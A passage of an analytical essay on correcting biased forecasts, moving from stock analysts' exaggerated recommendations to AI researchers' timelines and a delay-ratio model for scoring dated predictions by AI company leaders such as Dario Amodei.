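Credulous investors have a similar effect even when the analyst faces no penalty for exaggerating. If a share α of investors believe every report and the analyst cares about the average response, the exaggeration is b/α. With half of them credulous, the analyst again reports x + 0.2. The credulous half act on x + 0.2 and the informed half on x, so the average is x + 0.1. That is the response the analyst wants, so the analyst has no reason to exaggerate further. This resembles the pattern in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, where large traders subtract the exaggeration and small traders don't.

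If the share of credulous investors falls to a quarter, the exaggeration doubles to 0.4. Teaching some investors to correct the advice therefore inflates the reports further, which harms those who still believe them.

These results require a scale with no upper limit, which is reasonable for a share price forecast but not for a rating. Exaggerated ratings eventually reach the top of the scale, so every stock above a certain value gets a "strong buy". Kartik and colleagues note that the highest values then become indistinguishable, and no offset can separate them.

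### When an old offset stops working

An offset fitted to past reports is an estimate of b/k or b/α, so it is accurate only while that ratio stays the same. If an investor has learned to subtract 0.2 and a new rule doubles the penalty for exaggerating, reports become only 0.1 too high, and subtracting 0.2 leaves them 0.1 too low. If the share of credulous investors halves instead, reports become 0.4 too high, and subtracting 0.2 removes only half of the excess.

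The first correction of any source is especially vulnerable because it is based on reports the source made when it expected to be believed. The danger depends on how widely the correction is used. A correction can change an analyst's incentives if most readers apply it or a regulator publishes it, but not if one investor quietly lowers the analyst's ratings.

An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic would not respond this way. Sincere optimism is plausible, since analysts largely choose which companies to cover and may choose the ones they like. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that small traders follow recommendations but not earnings forecasts. An analyst who distorts on purpose would therefore inflate recommendations more than forecasts, whereas a sincere optimist would inflate both. The last forecasts before an earnings announcement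 are more often too low than too high, which suggests that at least some of the optimism in recommendations is deliberate.

A user can often detect a change in the source's behaviour before any outcomes arrive. The share of buy ratings fell by 15 percentage points in the second half of 2002, before anyone could measure the one-year returns on those ratings. A sudden change in the mix of reports or in the scale is a reason to shrink the old offset until new outcomes accumulate.

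### Honest analysts in a discounted class

A class offset penalises honest members of the class. Suppose half of the analysts at underwriting banks report the true value and half report 0.2 too much. The class offset is the average exaggeration, 0.1, and subtracting it from every report leaves the honest analysts' reports 0.1 too low and the others' 0.1 too high. Honest analysts who want investors to reach the right value must then add 0.1 to their reports. If they do, the average exaggeration rises, and so does the next offset. Honest promoters of public works face the same pressure under a standard uplift.

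There is evidence that recommendations from different classes of analysts perform differently. In *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) report that from 1996 to mid-2003, buy recommendations from independent research firms earned 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day more than those from investment banks, or almost 8 percentage points a year. But we can infer little about any individual analyst from an average gap of this size.

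Discounting only the reports that serve the source's interest is one way to protect honest analysts. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which investors do not know whether an analyst is biased. If the possible bias is small, investors can take unfavourable reports at face value, because an analyst who wants to push the price up has no reason to send them.

Another correction is to read each rating against the firm's own mix of ratings, which the 2002 rule made public. If two firms cover similar stocks and one rates 80 percent of them "buy" while the other rates 30 percent "buy", the average "buy" is at the 60th percentile of those stocks for the first firm and the 85th for the second. This correction requires no past outcomes, and the returns support it. The University of Michigan summary reports that buys from the firms that issued the fewest beat buys from the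 firms that issued the most by 50 basis points a month. For downgrades to hold or sell, the firms that issued the most buys did better, by 46 basis points.

With enough outcomes, the credibility formula moves weight from the class to the analyst's own record. But a good record does not prove honesty. In another model by Sobel, an adviser with opposed interests tells the truth to build credibility, then exploits it. Accuracy on minor questions may therefore deserve less weight when the stakes are high.

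### Secrecy, re-estimation and public scores

Withholding the exact formula helps most when the correction has a threshold. If investors discounted every firm with more than 60 percent buy ratings, a firm at 62 percent could escape the discount by downgrading a few minor stocks. Keeping the threshold secret, or replacing it with a gradual discount, makes such small adjustments less rewarding. Secrecy is less useful against general exaggeration, since analysts can see from trading how much investors discount their advice. Secrecy also prevents honest sources from checking whether the correction treats them fairly.

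Frequent re-estimation works if exaggeration is penalized, but not otherwise. Suppose the investor learns the true value after each round and subtracts the last round's exaggeration (the offset) from the next report. If the analyst knows the current offset and looks only one round ahead, the best exaggeration is (offset + b)/(1 + k). The table uses b = 0.1, with k = 0 for no penalty and k = 0.5 for a penalty.

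| Round | Exaggeration, free | Error after correction | Exaggeration, costly | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The investor's offset always lags behind the analyst's exaggeration unless exaggerating carries a penalty, in which case the exaggeration settles at b/k and the offset comes to match it. But if each outcome takes a year to observe, five rounds of adjustment take five years.

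Public scoring addresses the cause because it raises k. The 2003 settlement applied this idea by requiring firms to disclose how their analysts' recommendations had performed. The scores must be for the original reports, because if the scorer subtracts the offset first, exaggerating doesn't lower the source's score.

Scores must also cover everything the source publishes. After the settlement, many analysts began to label their favourite stocks "top picks", which restored a grade above "buy". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* that these picks earned abnormal returns of 17.6 percent a year, so the label was informative. But an earlier version, *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, reported that top picks were also more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank, and that institutions, unlike retail investors, could tell the good picks from the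 bad.

The deterrents to exaggeration can also weaken again. GAO found that analysts' pay could still depend on their firm's overall profits, including those from investment banking, and regulators have since relaxed some of the reforms, as Wu, Wilson and Wu note in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*. An offset estimated from the years just after the settlement may therefore be too small for later recommendations.

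## AI researchers' timelines and the offset proposed in 2015

Some stock analysts may be sincerely too optimistic because they chose to cover companies they like. People who work on AI also chose their subject. In 2015, the research group AI Impacts argued that this makes their timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach human level) too early by decades. The group tried to measure the bias so that readers could correct for it.

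AI Impacts had almost no resolved forecasts to work with. At least four of the seven AI researchers in its data who made predictions before 2000 wrongly predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 1988. But until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can resolve, so the resolved ones would look biased even if forecasters as a whole were not. AI Impacts therefore compared groups of forecasters with one another.

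Errors here are in years. A date that is too early has a negative error, so correcting it means adding years.

### The selection argument

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts assumes that a person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on a general optimism that has little to do with knowledge. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, because they think it is within reach.

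Suppose equally well-informed people predict dates for AGI that are spread around the correct date with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the tenth with the earliest predictions go to work on AGI. On average, their predictions will be about 18 years too early, and everyone else's will be about 2 years too late. The gap between the two groups is about 20 years, slightly more than the AGI researchers' bias.

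AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups' forecasts as upper limits on selection bias, because wishful thinking and other biases could also make insiders' dates earlier. It put the selection bias at no more than roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

AI Impacts conceded that expertise could explain the gaps instead. AGI researchers may name earlier dates because they know more, in which case their dates need no correction. Expertise could also make their dates later. If knowing the obstacles adds 10 years to their dates, an 18-year gap could result from a 28-year selection bias, and the gap would not be an upper limit on the bias.

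### Forty-one predictions

The gaps come from a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the original 95 predictions in 2012 and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', which would mean there was no gap to correct. AI Impacts called that finding doubtful in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) because of errors in the 2012 analysis.

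According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years from the collection, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. For each, it recorded the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000.

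| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The gap between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 18 years at the median, but it ranges from about 5 years among the most optimistic members of each group to 60 or more among the least optimistic. If predicted dates within each group have a standard deviation of 30 years, the standard error of the 18-year gap is about 14 years, so chance could have produced much of it. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier than the others, which could explain some of the difference. In a separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers.

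The gap between AI researchers and others depends on only six people. The coding could also make a date much too late, because someone who said that AI would obviously exist before 3000 would be recorded as predicting 3000. AI Impacts reports a median of 2101 for these six, which makes the gap 50 years, but it uses 2062 for the same group when comparing public statements with surveys, which makes the gap 11 years. The figures may differ because one comes from an older version of the data.

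### Publication bias

In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts gave further reasons to expect public predictions to be too early. People who expect AI soon are more worried or excited about it, so they write about it more, and publishers prefer surprising claims. Records can also omit negative predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no".

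These biases should be weaker in anonymous surveys, so AI Impacts compared survey medians with public statements by similar people. Four comparisons gave a single figure. The survey median was later than the public statements by 11, 7 and 23 years in three of them and earlier by 2 years in the fourth, for an average of about 10 years later. Three surveys of mixed groups fell within the expected range. Counting those as zero lowers the average to under 6 years, and AI Impacts estimated a publication bias of less than a decade.

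However, the 23-year difference uses 2062 as the median for "others". If the median is 2101, that survey's date is 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and the four differences average zero. The reasons for expecting a publication bias remain plausible, but these data hardly show one.

### Correcting a forecast from 2009

The offset applies, for example, to a survey of researchers at a 2009 AGI conference, whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. Because this was a survey, the publication offset is unnecessary. Adding two decades for selection into AGI research gives 2060. If the 50-year gap between AI researchers and others were also bias, the corrected date would be 2110.

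Both offsets are upper limits, so a cautious user would add less. Adding the full 20 years moves a forecast of 2040 to 2060, which is closer to the truth only if human-level AI arrives after 2050. If it arrives in 2030, the correction increases the error from 10 years to 30.

Selection effects remain a standard objection to expert timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites AI Impacts for the concern that surveys may include too many optimists.

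### Milestones that have resolved

Researchers' forecasts of narrower achievements allow a partial test for bias. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to June 2023. By his count, the researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six, which suggests no consistent bias.

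But all six milestones that arrived early had a forecast date of 2026, so he could count them in 2023 only because they were early. No milestone forecast for 2023 or before arrived early. The tally therefore combined slightly optimistic short-term forecasts with an incomplete record of the longer-term ones.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts looked much worse. Nine milestones had arrived by June 2023, some of them before the survey, and the researchers' dates were too late for all nine. The count is again one-sided, because the earliest date for any milestone was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. But the researchers had given each of eight milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as soon as it did. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones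 three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Someone who always answers "six years" will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the first forecast is 1 year too early and the second is 5 years too late. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents had always given the same number of years. An offset estimated from the first survey would therefore not have suited the second.

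The largest known misses are in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward), and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The errors below use 2026 as the outcome.

| Survey | Milestone | Median date | Error in years |
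|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | +40 |
| 2022 | Theorems worthy of top journals | 2037 | +11 |
| December 2024 | An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | +28 |

Adding two decades to any of these forecasts would have made it worse.

The direction of the error also depends on the kind of progress being forecast. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. An offset based on all 69 questions would have been close to zero and left both biases in place.

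### The expert panel of 2025–26

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In many cases, AI has progressed faster than forecast.

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

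Another question was how long a software task an AI can complete with 80 percent success, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

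Forecasters did overestimate progress on a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they expected a score of nearly 90 percent by the end of 2025, while the actual score stayed closer to 80. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Even people selected for short timelines have since shortened them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mainly because coding systems had improved faster than expected. The group's timelines shortened slightly more in the August update.

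### Which group is biased

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and professionals in industry and policy, so comparing these groups gives no offset for correcting insiders towards outsiders. Experts did expect much faster progress than the public, and where they disagreed with superforecasters, they tended to expect more progress.

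In Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Moving the experts' forecasts towards those of superforecasters or the public would generally have made them less accurate.

Like pollsters' house effects, a gap between two groups' forecasts does not show how far either group is from the outcome. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers (2033) and other AI researchers (2051) is consistent with every row of this table.

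| Human-level AI arrives | Error of AGI researchers | Error of other AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | +5 | +23 |
| 2033 | 0 | +18 |
| 2042 | −9 | +9 |
| 2051 | −18 | 0 |
| 2070 | −37 | −19 |

At least one group must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the gap between their forecasts. AI Impacts chose the direction of its correction by arguing that optimists are more likely to work on AGI. That may be true, and it would make AGI researchers' dates earlier than those of equally informed outsiders. But their dates could still be too late if nearly everyone underestimates the speed of progress.

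### A disputed finishing line

Forecasts of human-level AI may also have no agreed outcome to be checked against. Grace's surveys include two questions about it. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the dates by which researchers gave each a 50 percent chance.

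| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace had meant "task" to include whole occupations, so the date forecast for automating all tasks should have been the same as the date for all occupations or later, but it was 69 to 104 years earlier. The change of wording moved the forecast by several times the two-decade offset, so the choice of question affects the forecast more than the correction does.

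LEAP defines AGI more narrowly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when most panellists agree that such a system exists. In spring 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates apply only if it happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median date would be later. By contrast, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* in November 2026 that experts were saying superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

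The 2009 survey's forecast of 2040 could therefore be too late for AI that does office work and too early for machines that can do every job. Anyone correcting it must first decide which of these the respondents meant.

### Correcting people who have corrected themselves

Forecasters who know about their own bias may already have adjusted for it. Suppose an AGI researcher first guesses 2040, suspects that she is an optimist, adds 10 years and publishes 2050. If her first guess was 20 years too early, the right date is 2060, but a reader who adds the standard 20 years gets 2070, which is as far off as the published date. When a bias has shrunk for any reason, the full offset helps only if more than half of the original bias remains.

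Alexander objects to correcting AI timelines for bias. He knows some of the surveyed researchers and Metaculus forecasters, and says they think hard about their biases and try to allow for them. A reader who adjusts their forecasts replaces many considered guesses about bias with one made on the spot. Alexander also observes that people who expect AI soon and people who expect it late each assume that only the other side is biased. In 2023 he preferred to leave the range of forecasts he had reviewed, 10 to 40 years, unchanged.

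His own evidence weakens the objection for the surveys, because respondents whose answers shift by decades depending on how the question is worded have probably not thought about it enough to adjust for optimism. The objection is stronger for people who publish detailed forecasts and discuss their biases openly.

An offset estimated from past errors already accounts for forecasters' own corrections, because it measures only the bias left in their published forecasts. This is partly true of AI Impacts' gaps, which come from published dates, but those dates are from before 2015. If researchers have since read the selection argument and moved their dates later, adding the old offset would correct for the same bias twice.

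## Dated claims by AI company leaders

Most forecasts of human-level AI cannot be scored yet, but the heads of AI companies sometimes predict events only months away. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's own code. Under the interpretations of his prediction that anyone can score, the wait was 1.5 to 4 times as long as he had forecast. A single result is weak evidence about the accuracy of his next prediction, and there are few comparable claims by other leaders.

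### Ninety percent of which code

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) contains Amodei's exact words. He said of AI writing 90 percent of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", but said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted the "may", but the article's photo caption reported Amodei as saying without qualification that AI would be writing all code within a year.

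He did not specify whose code he meant, but the plainest reading is all the code that anyone writes. In September 2025, reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade the claim. Claude gave it an F, and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached finished products. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that put AI's share at 29 percent for US code in one programming language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

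By mid-2026 the total amount of code was growing so fast that AI's share of it had become unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), GitHub went from about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 to 275 million a week. If people were still making as many commits as in 2025 and AI tools made the rest, AI's share would be about 93 percent. This estimate is a guess, though, because Anthropic's Claude Code, the one AI tool with a published figure, accounted for only 4.5 percent of public commits.

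A narrower reading counts the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025, puts Claude's share of merged lines at about 50 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80 percent for May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In its October 2026 share sale prospectus, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes.

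The last figure may therefore not be comparable with the others, but all three fit a smooth curve. The odds that Claude wrote a given piece of code were about 1 to 1 in October 2025, 4 to 1 in May and 9 to 1 in September, so they doubled roughly every three and a half months. The share probably passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after the claim.

The most generous reading also counts scripts that engineers run once and throw away. Redwood Research thought that Claude was already writing closer to 90 percent than to 50 percent of all useful code at Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include these throwaway scripts.

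The table compares each wait with 4.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Reading | Actual wait | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful code at Anthropic | about 7 months | 1.6 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | 14–18 months | 3.1–4.0 |
| All code anywhere | more than 6 months | more than 1.3 |

Treating six months as the forecast, because it was the outer limit, gives about 2.7 for merged code instead of 3.6. So how one reads the forecast and which starting figure one uses change the measured delay by more than a factor of two, before any statistical analysis.

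In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it was true on many teams when his interviewer pressed him. Redwood Research judged it false, and was more troubled by his reluctance to admit the prediction was false than by the forecast. The post's estimate for a reasonable version of the claim was 9 to 15 months, which was either right or a little too early.

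### Why lists of missed deadlines mislead

Critics often compile lists of failed AI predictions. These lists can't measure bias, because they leave out the predictions that came true. For example, if the events a speaker predicts are as likely to arrive late as early, and about two thirds of the actual waits are within a factor of two of the forecast, a list of only the late ones would suggest multiplying the next forecast wait by about 1.7, even though it needs no correction.

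Counting hits as well as misses solves part of the problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But a hit rate doesn't show the direction of the bias, because a forecast with a deadline counts as a miss only if the event hasn't happened by then. If someone predicts an event within a year and it happens a week later, the forecast was far too cautious, yet it counts as a hit. Measuring the bias requires knowing how long each event actually took, including those that happened well before the deadline.

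Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, found that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 overestimated progress. Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress. This isn't a problem for correcting predictions by the same sort of people, but the finding of overestimation doesn't carry over to leaders who rarely name dates.

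A collector can even choose claims because they sound wrong, as long as the collector chooses them before the outcome is known. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's prediction, which the technology blogger had saved a year earlier, hoping to laugh at it later. The blogger concluded instead that AI might well be generating 90 percent of all new lines of code, because people were using it to build software that nobody would otherwise have written.

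### A set collected in advance

To avoid these problems, the next table includes every claim that Fore, Nolan or Taylor recorded before the outcome was known, if it came from an AI company or the head of one, gave a time no later than 2030, and was specific enough to check. The last condition excludes forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, because there is no agreed test for whether either has been reached.

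| Speaker | Claim | Time given | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg (Meta), Jan 2025 | An AI agent codes like a good mid-level engineer | During 2025 | On time, or up to 5 months late | 1.0–1.5 |
| Amodei (Anthropic), Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | 14–18 months (merged code) | about 3.6 |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | 12 months | Open after 18 months | more than 1.5 |
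| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's own projects | 12–18 months | Needs Meta's figures | – |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI invents hypotheses on a par with relativity | 3–5 years | Not yet due | – |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | AI makes very small discoveries | 2026 | On time | about 1 |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Autumn 2026 | about 0.4 |
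| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI may handle most or all of software engineering | 6–12 months | Open after 7 months | more than 0.8 |

Some of these scores involve judgement. For Zuckerberg's first claim, the evidence comes from another company. Anthropic reports that its staff considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, but its engineers are more skilled than a mid-level engineer. OpenAI's claim about significant discoveries counts as early because AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts. However, OpenAI was "pretty confident" about 2028, so it may have expected such discoveries sooner. Amodei's latest claim counts as open because Claude was leading only 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude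 is helping to build the next version*).

Four of the eight claims have a settled ratio. Those ratios average about 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, where half as long and twice as long cancel out. With so few claims and such a wide spread, the true average for AI leaders could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. These claims therefore give no good reason to lengthen or shorten the forecasts of AI leaders as a class.

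The direction of the error may also depend on the subject, as it did in the Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Forecasts for 2025 from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, registered in December 2024, were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores but far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

### The delay-ratio model

An offset in months would make little sense for claims that range from three months to five years, so the model works with ratios:

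log delay = log₂ (actual wait ÷ forecast wait)

A log delay of 1 means the event took twice as long as forecast, and −1 means it took half as long. A positive log delay means the forecast date was too early, so log delays have the opposite sign from errors. The model treats each log delay as the speaker's average, θ, plus noise with standard deviation σ.

Claims that are still open need special treatment. Statisticians call them censored, meaning that only a lower bound on the wait is known. Leaving them out makes speakers look more punctual than they are, because quick outcomes resolve first. Scoring them as if the event happened today has the same effect, and scoring them as permanent failures does the reverse. The model instead asks how likely the claim would be to remain open for this long if the speaker's average were θ:

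probability still open = Φ((θ − c)/σ)

Here c is the log delay so far and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. A 12-month claim that is still open after 18 months has c = 0.58. If σ = 1, the chance of a claim staying open that long is 28 percent for a speaker who is usually on time and 66 percent for one whose events usually take twice as long as claimed, so the open claim is evidence that the speaker is usually late. A five-year claim that is open after one year is very weak evidence, because it would probably still be open for either speaker.

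Finally, the model shrinks each speaker's average towards the group average, m. With resolved claims only, the speaker's own average gets weight n/(n + k), where k = σ²/τ² and τ is the standard deviation of θ across speakers.

### An illustration with three claims

Amodei's three claims about coding in the table illustrate how the model works, but the calculation doesn't measure his bias, because most of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that AI leaders as a group are on time (m = 0), that speakers typically differ from one another by a factor of two (τ = 1), and that each speaker's claims vary by another factor of two (σ = 1). The four settled claims have about the spread these values imply, but four claims are too few to show how much of that spread comes from differences between speakers.

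1. The 90 percent claim took about 16 months instead of 4.5, a ratio of 3.6 and a log delay of 1.83.
2. With one resolved claim and k = 1, the model keeps half of that, or 0.92, which corresponds to a delay factor of 1.9. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 4.2.
3. The claim about essentially all code was open after 18 months instead of 12, and the one about software engineering was open after 7 months instead of 9. Multiplying in the probabilities that they would still be open raises the factor to 2.3, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8.

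The answer depends heavily on what the user assumed about other leaders.

| Assumption | Delay factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are on time on average and differ by a factor of 2 | 2.3 | 1.2–4.8 |
| Leaders are on time on average and differ by a factor of 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Events usually take twice as long as leaders forecast | 3.1 | 1.5–6.4 |
| Events usually take half as long as leaders forecast | 1.8 | 0.9–3.6 |
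| As in the first row, but counting any useful code at Anthropic | 1.7 | 0.9–3.4 |

The eight claims can't rule out any of these assumptions, so a user could defend multiplying Amodei's next forecast by any factor from 1.5 to 3.

The intervals describe his average delay, and the next claim's delay will also vary randomly around that average. Under the first row's assumptions, a forecast of 12 months becomes 28 months, with a 90 percent range from 7 months to 9 years. Ten resolved claims would narrow the interval for the average to a factor of 1.4 either way, but the next event could still take less than a third, or more than three times, as long as the corrected forecast.

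Even these ranges are too narrow, because the claims are probably not independent. All three are about coding, and Amodei made two of them in the same answer. He also hedged the two open claims with "may", so it is unfair to treat their dates as his best guesses. Dropping those two claims brings the factor back to 1.9 and the interval to 0.8–4.2, which includes 1, or no delay.

Multiplication may also be the wrong correction. Amodei has told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI has advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The 90 percent claim was about a year late, which is as consistent with a fixed delay as with a ratio. For longer forecasts, the two corrections give very different dates. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei also said with 70 or 80 percent confidence that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields in two to four years. Multiplying the three-year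 midpoint by 2.3 gives early 2032, while adding one year gives early 2029. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, the later date already looks doubtful for at least some fields, but a user could not have known which correction to choose from a single resolved claim.

### Motives for early and late dates

The usual reason to expect early dates from AI company leaders is financial. Redwood Research notes that Amodei has an incentive to imply that AI is progressing fast and that his predictions came true. Anthropic moved closer to selling its shares to the public when it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Wanting to warn people about danger can also favor early dates. Amodei has called for a slowdown in AI development, and the case for one is stronger if powerful AI is near. Readers therefore can't assume that the commercial and safety motives cancel out.

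Executives also have reasons to forecast cautiously. Anthropic wants people to trust its warnings, and an executive whose predictions repeatedly fail to come true on time loses credibility. Amodei said in the interview that if progress stalled, people would spend ten years laughing at him. A company preparing a share sale may also want to seem ordinary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its prospectus for this reason. Some executives gain from modest forecasts because they sell to customers who employ many programmers. The day after Amodei's interview, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI might write 20 to 30 percent of code, not 90. Krishna gave no date, so the claim isn't in the table, but his figure was close to the one in *Science* and far too low for Anthropic's code.

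Leaders who expect listeners to stretch their dates could also respond by naming earlier ones, as stock analysts may do with their ratings.

### Goals and self-fulfilling forecasts

Some dated claims are targets rather than forecasts. When Zuckerberg said that 2025 would be the year of the AI engineer, he also hoped that Meta would be the company to build it. Targets are often deliberately ambitious. Suppose an executive sets goals that the company has a one-in-four chance of meeting on time. If waits vary by a factor of two, the typical wait will be 1.6 times the target, even if the executive knows the odds exactly. That ratio can still correct the executive's next target, but it would overcorrect a sincere forecast by the same person.

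Leaders can also help to bring about what they predict. Two of the three readings of Amodei's claim count code written at Anthropic, the company he runs. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as possible to test it and learn to use it better, which would raise Claude's share of the code without an equal gain in output. A leader's record on such claims therefore partly reflects how they manage their company, and it may not carry over to forecasts about unemployment or medicine, which depend on other people.

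Forecasts can also delay the events they predict. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If warnings about fast progress led to such an agreement, the predicted events would come late, and the model would record a bias in forecasts that would have been accurate without the pause.

Anthropic's latest claim combines several of these difficulties. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote in its November filing that it could "imminently" reach "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI. Anthropic defined that threshold itself and, in Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to build better AI is its core business plan. It also warned that its data arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only afterwards. The claim gives no date to correct, but if a reader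 takes "imminently" to mean three months, multiplying by 2.3 gives about seven months, with a range from two months to more than two years. Even this rough correction may be too large, because the factor comes from Amodei's interviews, and Redwood Research considers the company's precise written statements more reliable than his spoken ones.

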